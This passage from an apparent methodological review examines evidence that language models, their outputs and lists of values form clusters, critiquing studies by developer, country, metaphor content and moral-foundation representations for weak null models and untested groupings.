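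Other methods let people differ by degree. *PAL* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes each person as a weighted mix of a few prototypes, much like the combinations of extreme profiles in the European survey. Poddar and colleagues (2024) infer a person's position in a continuous space from their past choices and adjust the reward to match. In *LoRe*, Bose and colleagues (2025) build each person's reward model as a weighted sum of shared components, and report more accurate predictions for new users than with competing methods.

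Together with the 2025 results on demographics, this favours modelling individuals over assigning them to a few groups, at least for prediction. It is weaker evidence about whether types exist, because a weighted sum can imitate types by giving each person a weight near one on a single component. It could therefore predict well whether or not types exist. The weights would be more informative. If there are types, most people should be close to one component, with few in between, whereas a continuum would spread people across the mixtures. Checking this requires many choices from each person, because with only a few, noise could hide a real gap between types and the model's assumptions could create a false one.

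## Whether language models fall into value groups

Researchers have clustered language models with the same methods they use for countries and people. Some report groups by developer or by country, and others report that all models share one narrow set of values. The evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of models, because many are versions of each other and their answers change with the prompt.

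### A commercial cluster and a mixed one

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early grouping of language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 680 moral scenarios with no obvious answer, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die, and two possible actions for each. They put every scenario in six forms (three phrasings, each with the actions in both orders), drew ten answers per form and averaged the results. They then kept the models that were fairly certain and consistent across forms, and grouped them in a tree by how strongly their choices correlated.

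The tree had two main branches, a "commercial" cluster of models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google and OpenAI, and a "mixed" cluster of open models and two commercial ones from AI21 Labs. In the commercial cluster, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 correlated at 0.75 or more with each other, but at no more than 0.28 with any model in the mixed cluster. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences caused the agreement.

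The correlations average over six forms, so a single wording is unlikely to explain such a large difference. But the remaining commercial models correlated weakly with the mixed cluster, so they may lie between the two extremes. Dropping the uncertain models may also have removed cases that would have filled a gap. The description of the tree includes no linkage rule, bootstrap or null model. The division is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 was among the newest models included.

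### Groups by developer

Rahman and Salam compared 17 models' choices among the regional answers to CCD-Bench's 2,182 dilemmas. They conclude that models cluster by developer and only weakly by country. These are some of the heights at which pairs of models join in their tree.

| Pair | Developer | Height of join |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 | Microsoft and OpenAI | 0.0032 |
| Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 | Meta | 0.0033 |
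| Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 | Google | 0.0103 |
| Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 | Anthropic | 0.0398 |

Two models from different companies are as close to each other as the two Llama models are, while the two Claude models are 12 times as far apart. The smallest distances may also be noise. If a model chose regions at random in fixed proportions, two runs of the same model would typically be about 0.004 apart. The noise would be smaller if the model answered each dilemma the same way every time, but measuring how much smaller would require repeated runs.

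The distance also compares totals, so it ignores which dilemmas produced them. Two models could have a distance of zero if each chose the Nordic answer 20 percent of the time, even if they never chose it in the same dilemma. Comparing choices dilemma by dilemma would be a stronger test. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, with shares from 16.1 to 30.6 percent, so the branches separate models that share a first preference. Rahman and Salam bootstrapped several other statistics but not the tree, and they used only English prompts.

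In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six developers to rate how wrong 116 short scenes were, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. A PCA plot of the ratings appeared to show clusters by developer, most clearly for OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5. Kirgis identified these clusters by looking at the plot, used only one wording, and reports no test of the groups.

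The scoring method also varied by developer. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis calculated a score from the probabilities of the three most likely answers, while for the others he averaged ten answers. This probably matters little, because the two methods estimate nearly the same thing. Capability is a more serious alternative explanation. For almost every developer, larger and newer models were further from the average American's ratings, so a developer with mostly recent models would differ from the others for that reason alone.

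Two studies from 2026 compared the differences between developers' models with the differences among each developer's own models. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on 18 scales. The developers ranked similarly across the 14 scales that measure a clear fault, such as flattery or overconfidence. Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest fault score on 13 of them, and Meta had the highest on ten. The order was not consistent on three scales about opinions, such as views of economic inequality. Three scales are too few to rule out a pattern, but the evidence for developer differences concerns faults more than values.

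The consistent order is also weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.000006 implies. The calculation treats the 14 scales as independent, although several measure deference to the user and one is a reversed version of another. A single trait, such as capability, could put the developers in the same order on most of the scales. Meta's position depends heavily on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, Meta moves from fifth to third on two scales.

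Bosnjakovic also divided the spread of the developers' averages by the typical spread of models within a developer. This ratio ranged from 0.84 for false balance (treating strong and weak evidence alike) to 2.09 for moral sycophancy (deferring to the user's moral views). If developers made no difference and each had three models, the ratio would be about 0.6 by chance, and the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level would be about 1. The ratio for moral sycophancy is well above that threshold, but the ratio for false balance is below it.

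In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from economics. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but rates also varied widely among models from the same developer, from 1.5 to 53.7 percent for OpenAI and from 8.3 to 56.8 percent for Google.

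Some of the differences between models may come from their opponents. Nine larger models played only against fixed strategies, while the other 16 also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5 percent after its opponent defected, so its overall rate depends heavily on how often its opponents cooperated.

Affonso also tested whether models group by developer, using the words in which they explained their moves. The overall silhouette score was 0.001, which means almost no separation. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, but OpenAI's scored between −0.54 and −0.68, so they were closer to another developer's models than to each other. Models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same developer, but this ratio fell to 1.0 when Anthropic's models were excluded.

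This is evidence that one family is distinctive, not that model families generally are. But that family had less time to change, since its models were all versions 4.5 or 4.6, while OpenAI's ranged from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4.

The same study sorts models into four types by how they respond to an opponent's last move. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates 77.5 percent of the time after cooperation and 2.8 percent after defection, and the study calls it a "grudge-holder" because it rarely forgives. GPT-4.1 forgives even less often (72.2 and 1.5 percent), yet the study calls it a "strict reciprocator", along with most Claude models. An algorithm given only these two numbers would probably group Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-4.1.

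### One core of values far from people

Zhang and colleagues claim instead that advanced models "converge on a highly concentrated, idealized value core". They scored 106 models on Schwartz's ten values and compared the scores with those of the survey respondents from whom they derived their five human archetypes.

In the full ten dimensions, most models are further from even the closest country than the two most different countries are from each other (0.484). Some of this distance may come from the procedure, because the models responded to 625 designed scenarios while the people answered an ordinary survey.

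The evidence for a single core is weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' table of representative models, distances from the human average range from 0.41 for Hunyuan 7B to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These two models must therefore be at least 1.1 apart, twice the paper's average distance between humans (0.527). The researchers attribute the scatter mainly to small open models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both large commercial models, must be at least 0.9 apart. The models form compact clusters on a UMAP plot, but UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between clusters.

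Of the 22 models in the table, ten are closest to the Dynamic Challenger archetype, six to Conventional Authority and six to the Quiet Conformist. Six of the ten models closest to the Dynamic Challenger are from OpenAI. Only four of the 16 models from other developers are closest to that archetype, so the apparent consensus depends largely on counting OpenAI's six models separately.

The paper also notes that half of its representative models vary less than any national population. But this compares the variation in one system's repeated answers with the variation between different people. Comparing the variation between models with the variation between people would be fairer.

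Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, first tested whether models have stable preferences to compare. Each of 39 models answered the same five moral questions in 161 rounds, each time choosing one combination of answers from a different list of 100. A model's choices are consistent if they contain no contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Because the lists often left out a model's ideal answer, Seror compared each model's consistency with that of random choices from the same lists.

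Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95 percent of the random choosers. About two would reach that level by luck, and seven or more would do so only about 0.3 percent of the time if the tests were independent. Some models therefore have fairly stable preferences on these questions, but we can't tell which of the seven passed by luck. The other 32 may have stable preferences that the restricted lists hid, or their profiles may be mostly noise, which would make any grouping of them meaningless.

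To compare the seven models, Seror repeatedly mixed about 20 decisions from each and sorted the models into types whose combined choices were consistent. Pairs of models landed in the same type in 24 to 48 percent of 500 such mixtures. These percentages don't measure how often the models agree. The natural baseline is how often two samples of 20 decisions from a single model land in the same type, since even those might be separated. The groups also depend on a threshold, just as clusters depend on where an analyst cuts a dendrogram. If two models must share a type in 25 percent of mixtures to be linked, six of the seven are all linked to each other. At 35 percent, both Llama models are isolated.

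### How Tanzania joined the models

In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025) asked models 14 questions about money and clustered their median answers with those of people in an international survey. The dendrogram contained 48 countries and seven models. A k-means solution with three groups put Tanzania with the models, Georgia by itself and all the other countries together.

After seeing this result, the researchers suggested that the models might have absorbed East African views because AI companies hire many workers in Africa to rate and label text. The most specific evidence they cite concerns Kenya. If they are right, neighbouring countries should also be close to the models, and models trained with fewer East African raters should be further away, but they tested neither prediction. They acknowledge that they can't establish a cause without the training data. The analysis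 also covers dozens of countries, so one outlier in the models' direction is unsurprising.

Arithmetic better explains why the models grouped together. When asked what they would pay for a chance of winning $100, every model had a median answer of $90 for a 90 percent chance and $10 for a 10 percent chance. These are the average payouts, so the models agreed because they did the same calculation. Tanzania's place in the group suggests that its respondents also named unusually high prices, but they could have done so for reasons other than arithmetic.

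The analysis has several technical weaknesses too.

- **Scale.** For a 60 percent chance of $10,000, the models' medians averaged $5,964, while the published totals imply about $178 for the countries. Most other answers are below $100. If the researchers correlated raw answers, three large-number questions would have decided nearly everything. They standardised the answers for k-means but don't mention doing so for the dendrogram.
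- **Choice of distance.** They preferred correlation distance because its silhouette was 0.917, compared with about 0.552 for the alternatives. But correlation distance behaves like a squared distance, which raises silhouettes automatically. Squaring the distances behind a silhouette of 0.55 gives about 0.80 without any change in the data.
- **Cases.** The number of countries is 53 in the data description, 48 in the dendrogram and 42 in the k-means plot.

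The paper reports no bootstrap, null model or second set of questions. An easy check would have been to reword the questions or drop the lotteries and see whether Tanzania still clustered with the models.

### Chinese and American models

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. They used a 36-item questionnaire on moral foundations such as care and loyalty, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce are justifiable. They gave each survey to each model 20 times and standardised each respondent's answers to remove differences in their average ratings.

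All the models the researchers could compare answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' cosine similarity to American respondents was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese respondents. This difference was only 0.03 smaller in Chinese models, and on the moral questionnaire the researchers found no effect of a model's country of origin. Prompting in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese reduced the lean towards American answers only slightly. Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones, although the Chinese public is less accepting than the American public.

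Refusals left only 15 models in the main World Values Survey comparison. The regression also treats every pairing of a person and a model as a separate observation, so even a tiny effect of origin can look significant. Similarity to people also doesn't show whether the models form two groups, because Chinese and American models could all be closer to Americans and still differ from each other in some other way. Testing for two groups would require the distances between the models themselves.

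Earlier studies found national differences but tested fewer models. Haslett and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values while two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist ones. With only two models from each country, both American models would score higher than both Chinese ones on any given trait one time in six by chance. On CDEval, a benchmark from the same year, GPT-4 scored as more individualist than Baichuan-13B and Qwen-7B, according to Rahman and Salam. But those Chinese models were far smaller than GPT-4, so size could explain the difference.

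The other studies don't show a Chinese group either. In the CCD-Bench tree, DeepSeek is on a branch with Anthropic and Meta, while Qwen is on another with Google and OpenAI. The Chinese models in Zhang and colleagues' table are spread over three archetypes. The evidence is therefore against a large national divide on these surveys, but they don't cover topics where Chinese regulation might matter more, such as political leaders or territorial disputes.

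### Few cases and many relatives

A survey can include thousands of people, but a study of language models usually has only 15 to 30 models, chosen for popularity or availability. Many of these models share training data and methods, and some share weights. If six versions from one family correlate at 0.8 with each other, they provide about as much information on the average model as 1.2 unrelated models.

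Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. Developers train on much of the same internet text, and some train on other models' output. Haslett and colleagues note that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on output from GPT models. This resembles Galton's problem with neighbouring countries, except that nobody outside the companies knows exactly how the models are related.

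Differences in capability can also produce groups. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) clustered 15 models by how often they chose the same answer to legal questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 formed a tight cluster, and Claude Opus was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. Two models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly must agree on at least 80 percent of them, whatever their origins. Capability could also separate models on value questions, which have no answer key, because weaker models may misread the questions or pick an option by its position.

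Evasiveness has a similar effect. *REGARD* (2026) groups 19 models by the emotional tone of their answers and by how often those answers were generic. Model family did not predict the groups, and a high rate of generic answers defined one of them. The groups still differed in emotional intensity after the researchers removed the generic answers, but this is partly circular because intensity was one of the scores used to form the groups.

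### Answers that change with the prompt

Wording affects people's answers too, but some models have changed theirs so much that a person who did the same would seem careless. Three small OpenAI models in the 2023 moral survey answered each form of a question confidently, but often switched answers when the phrasing or the order of the two actions changed. In CCD-Bench, 15.5 percent of the selections of the Eastern European answer occurred when it was listed first of ten, compared with an expected 10 percent. Rahman and Salam rotated the order to balance out this effect.

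The language of a test can affect a model's score more than the choice of model does. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-item test with an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. Between 40 and 50 percent of the pairwise rankings of models in English reversed in Spanish or French, although some of those models were nearly tied. GPT-3.5's score moved 6.3 units between English and French, almost three times the largest distance between two models in English.

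In the published coordinates, leaving out GPT-3.5, the same model in two languages was 1.37 units apart on average, while two different models in the same language were 0.86 apart. Clustering these four models in one language would therefore reveal little about how they group in another. Including GPT-3.5 reverses this conclusion because it was far from every other model in French, which raises the averages to 1.96 and 2.59 respectively.

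The shifts that held up when the researchers resampled the questions were more than twice as large as their standard deviation across repeated runs, so random variation alone doesn't explain them. Most also held up under a new machine translation of the test. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences across five European languages on statements from voting advice tools. The effect of language seems to depend on the questions and the models, so each study has to measure it.

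### A fairer test

A test of value groups among models could proceed as follows.

1. Ask each question in several wordings, option orders and languages, repeat each version, and record refusals and generic answers separately.
2. Split the prompts at random into two halves and calculate each model's value profile from each half. The distance between the two profiles shows how far prompts and chance alone can move a model.
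3. Compare that distance with the distances between versions in one family and between models in different families.
4. Cluster families instead of models, either by averaging the versions or by drawing one at random from each family and repeating the analysis.
5. Resample prompts and whole families, and report how often each pair of families stays together.
6. Repeat the full analysis on simulated models that vary along a continuum, with capability as one of its dimensions.

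Several studies have done part of this. Scherrer and colleagues averaged over six forms of each question, and Bosnjakovic compared variation within and between developers. Affonso's removal of Anthropic is a simple version of the fifth step. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers within and between 23 models in 13 languages. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models, so models differ by more than the chance variation between answers. But most pairs of models were more alike than two people typically were, and the study measured the similarity of answers' content in general, not of the values they express.

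The most important omission in the studies by Rahman and Salam, Kirgis, and Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok is a comparison with a continuum.

The number of model families limits what even a good test can find. The easiest claim to check is one made in advance, such as that American models share similar values. The 20 models in the Chinese–American comparison belong to about 11 families, four of them American, and there are 330 ways to choose four families from 11. If the four American families were closer to each other than the families in any other set of four, the p-value would be 1/330, or about 0.003. A search for unknown groups among 11 families could detect only very wide gaps.

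Researchers could test the groups by fixing them and then predicting where new models will fall. These predictions may fail even if the groups were real, because model families change quickly. In Affonso's games, cooperation rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent in Google's Flash models between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3, and fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent in OpenAI's small models between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors, so researchers need to retest any grouping on current models.

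## Clusters in what models say and in lists of values

Researchers also cluster things that models produce or contain, such as answers to a prompt, words for values, or patterns in a model's internal activity. A cluster of texts or concepts doesn't show that any people or models share values. These studies usually represent each text by an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, which makes plots and standard clustering scores hard to interpret.

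### Two clusters of metaphors

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They turned the 1,250 answers into embeddings, plotted the first two principal components and reported "just two primary clusters". The larger cluster contains metaphors of time as a river, and the smaller one contains metaphors of time as a weaver. They present this as an example of an "Artificial Hivemind", their term for different models giving much the same answers to open-ended requests.

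The claim is about ideas in text. Someone who calls time a river may have the same values as someone who calls it a thief, so even two perfectly separate clusters would not be evidence of groups with different values. The case is still a good test of the methods because a second team has reanalysed it in detail.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics they had fixed in advance, including time. The first two components accounted for only 25 to 41 percent of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Jiang and colleagues shared the answers of 43 open-weight models from their wider study. In those answers, the first two components accounted for 18 to 19 percent.

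A low share means the plot leaves out most of the variation, but it doesn't rule out two clusters. Suppose the answers form two equal bell-shaped groups in 100 dimensions, with the same spread in every direction and centres four standard deviations apart. The groups barely overlap, yet the first two components hold only about 6 percent of the variance. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the only structure their result rules out is a small number of tight clusters.

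They therefore ran three clustering algorithms on embeddings with 128 or 256 dimensions: a mixture model with BIC, a spectral method, and HDBSCAN. The spectral method links each answer to its 20 nearest neighbours and estimates the number of groups from the resulting network.

| Method | New data, range over 12 topics | Original data, 43 models | Original data, 15 models at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
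| Mixture model, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 | 16–18 |
| Mixture model, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | 44 | not run |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral method | 4–23 | 4 | 1–3 |

The estimates for all 43 models range from 4 to 44 clusters, which is evidence against two clusters but doesn't support any other number. The evidence against two also depends partly on the settings. With a larger minimum cluster size, HDBSCAN found exactly two groups in the original data, and smaller samples sometimes gave two or one. The mixture model never gave a number near two, but selecting by BIC can add groups just to fit the shape of a distribution. The reanalysis doesn't compare these counts with counts from simulated answers that form a single smooth cloud.

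Reading the answers gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each answer compared time to. In the original data, 90.2 percent of the answers compared it to a river, 4.5 percent to a thief and 3.3 percent to weaving. The answers therefore form one very large group and many small ones, with no second main cluster. The labels don't cover all 25 models in the original plot, so weaving may have been more common in the plot than in the labeled answers.

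In the new data, 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river and 13.6 percent a weaver, but 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, 85.1 percent used a river and 5.2 percent used a pickpocket, the next most common image. The two-cluster description therefore understates how often models choose the same metaphor for time. Time was also an unusually favourable example, because each model's own answers were more alike on it than on any of the other 11 topics.

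### A stricter null model for similarity

The wider evidence for the Hivemind comes from 100 open-ended prompts. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues compared this with the similarity between answers to different prompts, which was typically 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to different prompts are a weak null model, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

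Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that used different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified the ideas by clustering the embeddings for 50 prompts and by having Claude Fable 5 label the answers to 15 prompts.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8, % |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32 |
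| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20 |
| Same prompt and model, any ideas | not reported | 61 |

The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues, who used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Its share is still 1.9 to 3.1 times as high as under the stricter null model. But the row includes pairs that express the same idea, which the null model leaves out. Any group of writers who sometimes repeat an idea would probably also have a higher share than under this null model, so this difference doesn't show that models repeat themselves more than people do.

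That would require human answers to the same prompts. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and many might do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Human comparisons do exist for other tasks. Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories from ten models were consistently more similar to each other than stories by people on a Reddit writing forum were. This result and those of *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, discussed in the last section, support the general claim that models write less varied text than people, but they are not evidence for two clusters.

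Another measurement in the original paper has no null model. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight different models on average. If each model had its own distinct style, all 50 could come from one model. If the models were indistinguishable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25. Nobody has worked out how many to expect from 25 models, or 25 people, with ordinary differences in style.

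The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models, because the sampling method had not removed the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other prompt wordings, such as asking for a metaphor that avoids clichés, and all five made the embeddings more varied. But even the two wordings that helped most raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which was not a significant change. Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their word choices more random, did little to vary their stories.

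Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. They had already conceded in their original paper that the contrast between river and weaver "may oversimplify the multidimensional nature of creative expression".

### Lists of values built from embeddings

To compare the values that people and models express in text, researchers need a list of values, and some build one by clustering embeddings of value words. Embeddings place words close together if they have similar meanings or uses. Schwartz's circle instead places values close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. A cluster of value words may therefore contain near-synonyms without showing which values the same people hold.

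Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, along with people's judgments and reasons, and asked language models to judge them too. Software extracted 3,783 different value expressions from the reasons, many as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". Hierarchical clustering reduced these to 73 groups, the number that gave the highest silhouette score. Five annotators then moved expressions between groups, removed incoherent ones and merged overlapping groups, leaving 60 values.

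The best silhouette was only 0.09, so an expression was typically about 9 percent closer to its own group than to the nearest other one. This is poor evidence for 73 separate groups, but it isn't strong evidence against them, because the silhouette in the earlier example of two groups in 100 dimensions is about 0.04 even though the groups barely overlap. Comparing 0.09 with the best score from simulated embeddings without clusters would show whether 0.09 is unusual.

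The editing improved the list for its purpose. Four of the five annotators proposed the same final version, which shows that people found the categories sensible. But the annotators all started from the same 73 groups, so their agreement doesn't show that there are 60 moral values.

Russo and colleagues used the list to show that models rely on fewer values than people do. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Merging or splitting categories would change both figures, but the difference between them is probably less sensitive to such changes, because the same list applies to both and autonomy alone accounts for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions but only 5.5 percent of people's. Repeating the comparison with the original 73 groups, or with 30 broader ones, would test whether the difference holds.

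Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option in 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. This gave 2,288 different values. They embedded the values, grouped them with k-means, had GPT-4o name each group, and repeated the process on the groups until four remained:

- Exploration & Growth
- Security & Stability
- Achievement & Impact
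- Benevolence & Connection

The researchers themselves chose to have four levels, with four groups at the top, to keep the framework clear while covering all the values. A formula then set the number of groups at the levels in between, so that each level has about 12 percent as many groups as the one below. For 2,288 values, this gives 276 groups, then 33, then 4. The published framework has 175, 33 and 4, probably because the researchers merged groups with similar names. These numbers come mainly from the researchers' settings and would be much the same for any list of 2,288 words.

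To check the result, two of the researchers independently sorted 458 of the values into the four groups. They agreed on 423, and the algorithm's choice matched theirs for 96.7 percent of those. If we count the other 35 as failures, the figure falls to 89 percent. This is good evidence that the algorithm sorts values into the four groups much as people would. It isn't evidence that the four groups exist, because people can also agree on how to sort things into arbitrary groups. Two people with a tape measure would agree almost perfectly on which men belong in each of the three height slices.

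The four groups can still be useful for describing models. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all tended to choose options based on growth over those based on connection. This finding could hold even if there is no natural boundary between the two groups. It would be more convincing if it also held with three, five or six groups.

The algorithm comes from Huang and colleagues' *Values in the Wild* (2025), an Anthropic study that extracted values from conversations with Claude and arranged them in a hierarchy. The analyst gives the algorithm a target number of top-level groups, so the number of groups in any hierarchy it produces is not a discovery about values.

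### Which languages share stereotypes

The tree in *StereoTales* has been tested more than either list of values, though it groups languages by stereotypes rather than values. The study had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages, each with one fixed fact about the main character, such as a religion or an income level. It then looked for other traits that the models gave such characters unusually often. A panel of people in the UK judged which of these associations were harmful. The tree joins languages that share many harmful associations, using Jaccard distance and average linkage.

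Across 1,000 resamples of the 236 associations, the branch with French, Italian and Dutch had 81.2 percent support, while no other set of three languages had more than 24 percent. The branch with Spanish and Portuguese had 40.5 percent, only slightly more than a branch with just French and Italian (34.5 percent).

The paper says that both clusters "survive" the bootstrap. That is a generous description of the second, which was missing from most of the trees but still appeared far more often than it would by chance. If a tree of ten languages joined groups at random, any given pair would form a branch about 7 percent of the time, and any given set of three about 1 percent. Spanish and Portuguese therefore share more harmful associations than a typical pair of languages, but whether they form their own branch depends on which associations the sample includes.

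The settings of the stories may explain that similarity. Among characters whose origin was clear, 67 percent in the Spanish stories and 80 percent in the Portuguese ones came from Latin America. The bootstrap can't test this explanation, but one could compare only stories with characters from the same region and see whether the branch remains.

### Moral directions inside OLMo

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) clusters the six categories of moral foundations theory using patterns inside OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. The theory predicts two groups: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into communities.

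For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier to distinguish sentences about it from matched neutral sentences, using only the model's internal activity at one layer. The classifier's weights define a direction in that activity, and the cosine between two directions measures how similarly the model represents the two foundations. Reblitz-Richardson repeated this at all 16 layers and used Ward linkage to build a tree of the six directions at each layer.

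None of the 16 trees had the two predicted groups. In the published matrix for layer 7, the average cosine is 0.265 for foundations in the same predicted group and 0.260 for foundations in different groups, so the grouping makes almost no difference there.

The formal test compares the predicted split with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such splits in total, so even a perfect result would give a p-value of 0.10, which misses the 5 percent level. The observed p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80, so the predicted split never ranked above fourth. This is mild evidence against the two groups in this model, but the test could easily miss a weak tendency. With eight foundations there would be 35 equal splits, and a perfect result would give a p-value of 0.03.

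Reblitz-Richardson reports a different pattern as the most consistent, with care and sanctity in the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers, perhaps because both concern protecting something vulnerable. But if we divide six items into two groups at random, any given pair ends up together at least 40 percent of the time, or at about six of 16 layers. There are 15 pairs, and neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other, so it is not surprising that one pair is together at ten layers.

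In the study's bootstrap, which resampled the training sentences 200 times, the directions were mostly stable from the seventh layer onwards. The bootstrap didn't test whether the branches were stable. Rebuilding the tree from each resample would show how often care and sanctity stay together when the sentences change.
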